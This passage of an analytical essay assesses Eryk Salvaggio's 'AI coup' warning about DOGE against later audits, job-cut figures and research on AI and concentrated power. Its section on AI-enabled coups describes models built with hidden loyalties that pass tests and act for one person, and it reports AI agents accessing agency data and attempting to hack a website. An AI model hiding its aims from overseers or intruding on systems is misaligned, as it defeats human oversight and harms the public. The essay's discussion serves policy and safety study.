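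GAO did not allege that anyone had stolen or misused data, and its findings at the agencies that cooperated were mixed. At the National Labor Relations Board, it found no evidence that DOGE staff had entered the personnel systems they had requested access to. At the Treasury, it found that DOGE had broad access to three payment systems between January and April 2025, that the department had not fully applied its own security controls, and that one DOGE team member had failed to secure information properly. Salvaggio had written that DOGE tried to take over the payment system. The audit confirms that DOGE had access, but access alone does not show that DOGE decided which payments to make.

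Congress's auditors struggled, as Salvaggio had expected, but the agencies resisted them mostly by sending lawyers' letters or not responding, and did not need to claim that neural networks were too hard to understand.

### How DOGE ended

Kupor, the federal personnel director, said DOGE had ended by November 2025, but its temporary organization did not legally expire until 4 July 2026. GAO notes that the US DOGE Service and the teams inside agencies could continue after that date.

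Some DOGE staff became ordinary officials. At OPM, at least three of the early arrivals moved from temporary to permanent jobs within weeks, including a former head of human resources at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and James Sullivan, who became chief of staff to OPM's director. Most didn't stay at the agency. Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Workers Must Be Named in Data Access Lawsuit, Judge Orders* (2026) reports that Cote ordered the release of 16 names, and that the government told her only five of OPM's DOGE agents still worked there. Joe Gebbia, an Airbnb co-founder who had joined DOGE, became head of a new federal studio for redesigning government websites.

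### Jobs cut and work taken over by AI

The federal government had about 2.4 million civilian employees at the start of 2025, not counting the postal service. In October 2026, Rogelberg put the reduction at about 300,000, or one in eight. In August 2025, Kupor had predicted a cut of that size and expected about 80 percent of the departures to be voluntary. Voluntary departures include people who took the resignation offer after OPM told them it could not guarantee their jobs.

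These figures count departures but don't show how many of the departed employees' tasks are now done by software, by remaining colleagues, or by nobody. According to FedScoop, the government reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, nearly 70 percent more than the year before, but one "use" may be a tool that saves a few minutes on a form or a system that does most of an office's work.

*Complementarity, Augmentation, or Substitutivity?* (Resh, Ming and colleagues, 2025) estimated what AI could do in several hundred federal occupations. The researchers had a language model identify nine kinds of knowledge, skill and ability for each occupation from official job documents, then score how far AI would support each one, change how people used it, or replace human work. The average scores were 3.56 for support, 3.31 for change and 2.38 for replacement. Even for clerical jobs, which scored highest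 for replacement, the model predicted that AI would automate routine tasks without eliminating the position. Based on these results, Resh and colleagues warned against blunt cuts that rely on AI to replace staff.

Their study is a model-based forecast, and they call it a prototype that still needs validation. It also covers the near term as it looked in 2025, and AI agents can now do much longer tasks on their own. But an agency that dismissed people in early 2025 could only have replaced them with the AI available then, so the estimate is better for judging those decisions than for judging what would be possible now.

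The order of events fits Salvaggio's account better than the savings do. Nextgov reported that in August 2025, after most of the year's big cuts were under way, the federal chief information officer said the administration hoped AI could mitigate the staffing losses. A manager who had planned to replace people with software would normally have the software first. But an administration that simply wanted a smaller government would also look for tools afterwards, without necessarily having used AI as an excuse for the cuts.

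### The essay's forecasts

Some of the developments Salvaggio described were already planned when he wrote, and he set no deadlines. The verdicts below cover events through early December 2026.

| Forecast | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A central repository of federal data | An order to share and consolidate records, and some linked systems; no single repository established | Partly borne out |
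| A government chatbot | GSAi in March 2025, then USAi for other agencies in August 2025 | Borne out |
| Deep cuts to the civil service | About 300,000 fewer employees | Borne out |
| AI doing the work of those who left | More reported uses of AI; no measure of the work it took over | Unknown |
| Work moved to private contractors | DOGE cancelled contracts as well as cutting staff; no overall comparison | Unknown |
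| A national crisis caused by AI in government | None established in the court rulings and audits of DOGE | Unknown |

The repository began as Shedd's plan for contract data. Trump went much further on 20 March 2025, when he signed an executive order on "information silos". He directed agencies to share and consolidate unclassified records with one another and sought data from state programmes that receive federal money. Musk had argued that fraud flourished because the government's databases "don't talk to each other". That year, the immigration service connected SAVE, its system for checking citizenship, to Social Security records so that states could check voters' citizenship in bulk. Linked databases can give officials much of the power of a single repository, so the forecast deserves partial credit even without one.

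The chatbot was easy to predict because work on GSAi had already begun. Its successor, USAi, differs in one respect from what Salvaggio feared, because it launched with models from several competing companies. An agency that can switch between models depends less on whoever wrote the system prompt for any one of them. But the General Services Administration still controls the platform agencies use to reach the models.

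The VA case points against the forecast about contractors, because DOGE's script flagged contracts on the ground that the department's own employees could do the work. Companies now supply models to many agencies, but that alone does not show that they took over the jobs of people who left. Settling the question would require tracing particular tasks from the employees who used to do them to whoever does them now.

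Salvaggio's worse case, a crisis that killed people, would be hard to miss, but a foreign adversary that got in through AI-written code could stay hidden for a long time. One of the hackers in the 2015 breach remained in OPM's network after the agency had found and expelled another. In September 2026, Nextgov reported that OpenAI agents had accessed Census and SEC data and tried to hack the Education Department's website. Those agents came from outside the government, whereas Salvaggio predicted that systems the government had installed itself would fail.

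## Reception, rival explanations and the concentration of power

Other critics of DOGE took up Salvaggio's essay. Gil Duran, whom WNYC's *The “Cognitive Élite” Seize Washington* introduces as a journalist and former Democratic operative, writes The Nerd Reich, a newsletter about right-wing technologists who want to take the federal government apart. His article *Silicon Valley's Playbook and the AI Coup* called the essay a "must-read" and summarized it at length. The blog beSpacific reposted the essay's opening, and the same passage went out on a mailing list at the Polytechnic University of Turin. On 6 April 2025, the day after more than 1,400 protests against Trump's policies, Salvaggio appeared on *DOGE and the United States of AI*, an episode of Tech Policy Press's own podcast, The Sunday Show. The other guests were a privacy specialist from the American Civil Liberties Union, a researcher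 documenting the founding of the US Digital Service, and a professor of English.

None of this shows that the essay changed what anyone did about DOGE. The day after Salvaggio published it, The Atlantic ran a similar warning by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, so later writers on DOGE and AI did not necessarily get the idea from him.

### Was AI the excuse or the reason?

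About seven weeks after the essay appeared, Feeney (2025) found DOGE's supporters as confused as its opponents about what Trump and Musk wanted from it. Trump and Musk might have been trying to balance the budget, cut regulation, make government more efficient or attack Trump's enemies. Salvaggio describes AI as a cover for aims like these, but Henry Farrell, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks that for some people AI was itself a reason to cut the government.

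After Trump announced DOGE but before it got going, Farrell spoke to someone close to it, though not formally part of it. Farrell objected that tearing out the government's capacity to make decisions would hurt the country. In his paraphrase, the person replied that this didn't matter because we'd have AGI by late 2026. Farrell's *Should AGI-preppers embrace DOGE?* argues that cuts like DOGE's follow naturally from this belief. If a data centre will soon hold thousands of artificial geniuses, there seems little point in keeping large agencies to organize and fund human scientists.

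Farrell later developed the argument with the statistician Cosma Shalizi in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They say that people who expect AGI tend to picture a bureaucracy as a chain of command in which orders get lost or distorted on the way down. AI agents that do exactly as they are told would seem to solve that problem, and anyone who also believes that officials exist to carry out the leader's programme will welcome AGI as a way to replace them. Farrell and Shalizi quote Dean Ball, later the main drafter of Trump's AI Action Plan, who wrote that chief executives would soon say "jump" and have thousands or millions of agents answer "how high?" Ball connected this with the theory that the president has absolute command of the executive branch, and thought that AI might make such command far more achievable by the end of Trump's term.

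If Farrell's contact was typical, Salvaggio read too much into the order of events at DOGE. The cuts came before any working replacement, and he took this as a sign that the replacement was an excuse. But someone who sincerely expects AGI within two years has little reason to wait for the software before dismissing people they think will soon be redundant, even if doing so is reckless.

The contact may well have been atypical. Farrell and Shalizi rely mainly on this one unnamed person and on writers outside DOGE for their account of what people around it believed. They also say that DOGE had "many overlapping causes". Farrell adds in Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* that he would be startled to learn that Russell Vought, the White House budget director, had been reading technologists' manifestos. Vought had his own reasons for wanting a smaller civil service, which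 didn't depend on a forecast about AI.

Farrell and Shalizi think it is wrong to picture government as a chain of command, because officials at every level have to choose between aims that nobody can measure on the same scale. The Work Projects Administration, a New Deal jobs agency, had to weigh immediate help for the unemployed against spending that would stimulate the economy. Farrell and Shalizi also doubt that current models or their near descendants will make such choices more reliably than groups of people do. That doubt may not last, given how fast the models have improved. Their first objection would still apply to a much better model, because people who disagree about which aim matters more would still disagree after reading its answer.

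### The case for DOGE, and for AI without it

Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, made the most interesting case for the project in *DOGEmaxing* (2025), published eight days after DOGE began. He wants a smaller, more libertarian state, but he had long distrusted the usual strategy of cutting taxes and letting public services decay. He argued that the size of a democratic government depends on what voters demand. Borrowing makes programmes feel cheap to voters, and officials respond to badly run services with more spending and regulation, so the strategy can leave the government bigger than before.

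Hammond's alternative was to use software to improve core services first. That would make room for private companies to take over some of the government's functions, as Uber and Lyft had displaced regulated taxis. Competing platforms might use AI to settle disputes or to keep track of who could be trusted. He thought DOGE was finally putting this strategy into practice.

The argument is good, and DOGE did badly by its standard because it cut staff and grants before improving services. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) concluded that DOGE may have made AI harder for agencies to adopt by presenting it as a way to reduce the workforce. Hammond's essay also complicates the idea that AI was a pretext. He wanted AI to bring about a political change that many voters would oppose, much as Salvaggio feared, but he said so publicly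 and gave his reasons.

Hammond also saw the dangers. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) warns that AGI could push a society toward a "despotic Leviathan", a state with greatly increased powers of surveillance and control. It also describes the opposite danger, that private groups with AGI become so effective that the state loses its legitimacy. Hammond's hope that companies would take over public functions seems to me closer to the second danger than he acknowledged in January.

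Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, come closer to Salvaggio's view. A new president's orders often have no effect until civil servants change what they do, and their numbers and long careers slow every president down. If AI does their work, a president can redirect a welfare programme or an immigration agency by changing an instruction. Schneier and Sanders write that Trump's purge might be the last time a president has to replace people to change what the government does. They acknowledge the democratic argument that newly elected leaders could carry out their voters' wishes quickly, but they fear what an authoritarian would do with the same power.

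*DOGE's Flops Shouldn't Spell Doom for AI in Government* (2025), also published by Tech Policy Press, blames DOGE's failures on the aims of its leaders. Unlike Salvaggio, it considers AI in government a worthy goal. The Biden administration had disclosed more than 2,000 applications in development, including tools to assess disaster damage and find fraudulent medical bills. The article argues that a better DOGE could have coordinated the existing projects and made each agency publish how it would protect civil rights. AI could have translated government services into more languages, or done a first review of documents for Social Security disability claims. About 30,000 people die each year while waiting on those claims.

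Schneier and Sanders's two essays are in tension. If a single instruction can turn an automated agency to a new purpose, a well-meaning government that automates its agencies also makes them easier for its successor to misuse. They want laws, public disclosure and independent inspectors to prevent this. But they also report that the Trump administration fired inspectors general and avoided or ignored transparency rules, so these safeguards were weakest under the kind of leader they should restrain. Their proposals for translation and document review are safer than their general argument, because people would still make the decisions.

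### What would settle the disagreement

Internal messages and budgets from early 2025 would be the most helpful evidence of whether DOGE's leaders expected AGI soon or wanted an excuse. Leaders who expected AGI would have planned around a date, paid for models and computing, and kept the technologists who could install them, while leaders who wanted an excuse would have cared little whether the tools worked. The administration dismissed many of the Digital Service's technologists, which counts against a serious plan to automate, although a badly managed plan could look the same. The humanities grants also point to an excuse, but the engineer who wrote the veterans' script seems to have believed in what he was doing. DOGE probably contained both kinds of people, so it may not have had a single motive.

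A simpler explanation, in which AI hardly matters, is that the cuts were meant to cripple the government so that the public would support a smaller one. The writer Kurt Cobb considered this possibility in *DOGE and (mis)understanding AI* (Resilience, 2025). Evidence that DOGE made similar cuts wherever it went, whether or not anyone there had mentioned AI, would favor this explanation over Salvaggio's and Farrell's.

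Schneier and Sanders's view needs evidence from other governments. They praise Canada for disclosing its uses of AI and consulting the public about them. If such systems improve services and keep working fairly after a hostile party takes office, Salvaggio's suspicion of automated government is too broad. But he is right to ask who controls a system before asking how well it works if each new government quietly rewrites the system's instructions.

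### Did warnings about extinction help?

Salvaggio forecasts a national crisis and puts part of the blame on people who warn of existential risk from AI, the possibility that it causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. He thinks their lobbying persuaded legislators to leave AI to Silicon Valley. He notes that Musk also gives such warnings.

He supports the claim with Langdon Winner's argument about the atom bomb and its authoritarian chain of command. In Salvaggio's reading, Winner also warned that the mere belief that a technology is dangerous can make the institutions around it rigid, and that this rigidity can spread to the rest of society. AI could then concentrate power even if it were less dangerous than the bomb, as long as legislators believed it was as dangerous.

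The mechanism is plausible, but Salvaggio's one example of it is weak. When politicians rallied behind American AI companies after DeepSeek's release, they were reacting to Chinese competition, and a legislator who had never heard of extinction risk could have done the same. He also treats extinction risk as a myth because, he argues, a system that combines words cannot destroy anyone. That was a poor argument even in 2025, since people were already connecting language models to tools that run code. Even if the danger were real, it would not follow that a few companies should manage it.

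*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two beliefs that Salvaggio treats as one. Some people think that whoever first builds superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, will control it and dominate everyone else. They tend to conclude that the United States and its allies must stay ahead, which favors the leading American companies. Others think that nobody will be able to control it. On that view, handing it to a technical elite makes no sense, because the elite would lose control too.

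Salvaggio's charge fits the first group much better. Talk of AGI can also serve companies without mentioning extinction. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes the related complaint that governments use the supposed race to AGI as an excuse not to deal with the harm present systems do.

People worried about AI risk disagreed about DOGE. *DOGE Might Be Worth Influencing*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many of them write, recommended DOGE as a route to "a beneficial post-AGI future" because Musk, and possibly much of the cabinet, listened to its young staff. The post acknowledged concerns about how politicized DOGE was, but its recommendation is still close to what Salvaggio feared, which was that people would see a small unelected group with great power and hope to steer it. A reader replied that DOGE's real purpose was to provide a pretext for firing anyone who might get in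 Trump's way.

The best reply to Salvaggio is that some risk researchers study the concentration of power he accuses them of encouraging. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examines two main threats from AI that companies use internally. The companies could lose control of it, or one of them could gain enough power unnoticed to disrupt democratic institutions. The paper recommends that companies set up their own oversight bodies and tell selected people and government agencies what the internal systems can do. Two other accounts, both from early 2025, explain in more detail how AI might concentrate power.

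### AI-enabled coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, so anyone planning a coup has to win enough of them over. The paper considers what happens once AI surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and stresses that the AI of early 2025 was nowhere near this.

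First, a leader could replace people who might refuse orders with AI that obeys only the leader. In one of their scenarios, a popular president orders AI into every part of the executive branch and demands that it put presidential directives first, with minimal checks on whether they are legal. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts allow it. Even well-meaning designers would face a hard problem, because the president and the courts may disagree about what the law requires in a constitutional crisis, and someone has to decide in advance which of them the AI should obey.

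Second, AI could be secretly loyal to one person. The head of an AI company who had already replaced its researchers with obedient AI could tell that AI to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would pass it on to their successors, behave well in tests, and eventually run military systems. When the time came, they would act for that person. Researchers had already trained models to hide their aims until a certain moment, though Forethought judged in 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to detect.

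Third, a few people might have far better AI than everyone else. Rising costs could reduce the number of leading developers, and a government might merge those that remain into a single project. Executives or officials there could keep the strongest models for themselves. They could then hack the army's robots, build weapons in secret, or use superhuman political advice to win elections and dismantle the checks on their power from within.

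To prevent this, Forethought wants developers to train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, to let independent auditors look for secret loyalties, and to share their best systems with several institutions. It also wants governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier and ensure that nobody commands enough of it to seize power. A powerful leader could abolish these rules, but Forethought answers that some would be hard for one person to remove, and that many potential plotters would act only if they had an easy opportunity.

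DOGE's record gives some reason to doubt the first part of that answer. Trump overrode earlier restrictions on data access with one order, and the personnel office opened its systems to DOGE within days, while the courts took months to respond. Rules that engineers build into the AI might hold up better than rules that officials can waive, but only if the same leader cannot order the engineers to change them.

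### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without a coup. It also discusses the economy and culture, but its account of government bears most directly on DOGE. The paper argues that states serve their citizens partly because of elections, but that their dependence on those citizens may matter even more. A state needs its people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, so it has reason to educate them and some reason to listen to them. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to give them less say.

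AI could weaken a government's dependence on its citizens in several ways at once. If AI does most of the work in an economy, taxes will come mainly from the profits AI generates. If it runs the police and the army, the government will no longer need the consent of police officers and soldiers, and it will be able to predict and stop protests more easily. If it drafts and interprets laws, citizens may struggle to understand the rules they live under. They might still vote, and might enjoy less crime and better services, but their votes would have less and less effect on what the government does.

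Power can concentrate without anyone planning it, as each agency adopts AI to save money and each country adopts it because its rivals have. The usual remedies can also replace one problem with another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people avoid poverty but come to depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

The comparison with oil suggests what could happen with AI, but doesn't prove that it must. Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions when the money arrived. Citizens of wealthy democracies might likewise keep control of governments that no longer need their labor. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that oil never replaced Norway's soldiers, judges and civil servants. The part of their argument about replacing these workers has the least precedent to test it against.

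They propose measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight of important decisions, taxing AI revenue, and building faster and more representative democratic processes. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, since any country that adopts them may fall behind the others, and they admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

### How the three accounts differ

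| | AI coup | AI-enabled coup | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| How capable the AI must be | Plausible enough to justify dismissing staff | Better than top experts at skills useful for seizing power | Good and cheap enough to replace people in most work |
| Who gains | The president's administration and the technologists who run its systems | One person or a small group, such as a head of state or company leader | Early adopters at first; in the end, perhaps no human at all |
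| Does anyone intend it? | Mostly yes | Yes | Nobody needs to |
| Proposed response | Defend democratic decisions and ask who controls the systems | Legal limits, audits, several suppliers and shared access | Measure human influence, limit AI and strengthen democracy |

Salvaggio is the least consistent of the three on intent. He accuses technology leaders of knowingly installing unsuitable systems, but he also calls the coup "banal" and says it arises from collective decisions about how much power to give machines. The second description is close to gradual disempowerment, and it would be true even if everyone at DOGE had been sincere. This description also makes his advice harder to follow, because asking who controls a system is less useful when many people have each handed over a little control.

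The remedies differ for the same reason. Forethought wants to spread powerful AI among many institutions so that no single group can use it against the rest. That would make a coup harder, but each institution could still replace its own people with AI, and the government could still end up with little need for its citizens.
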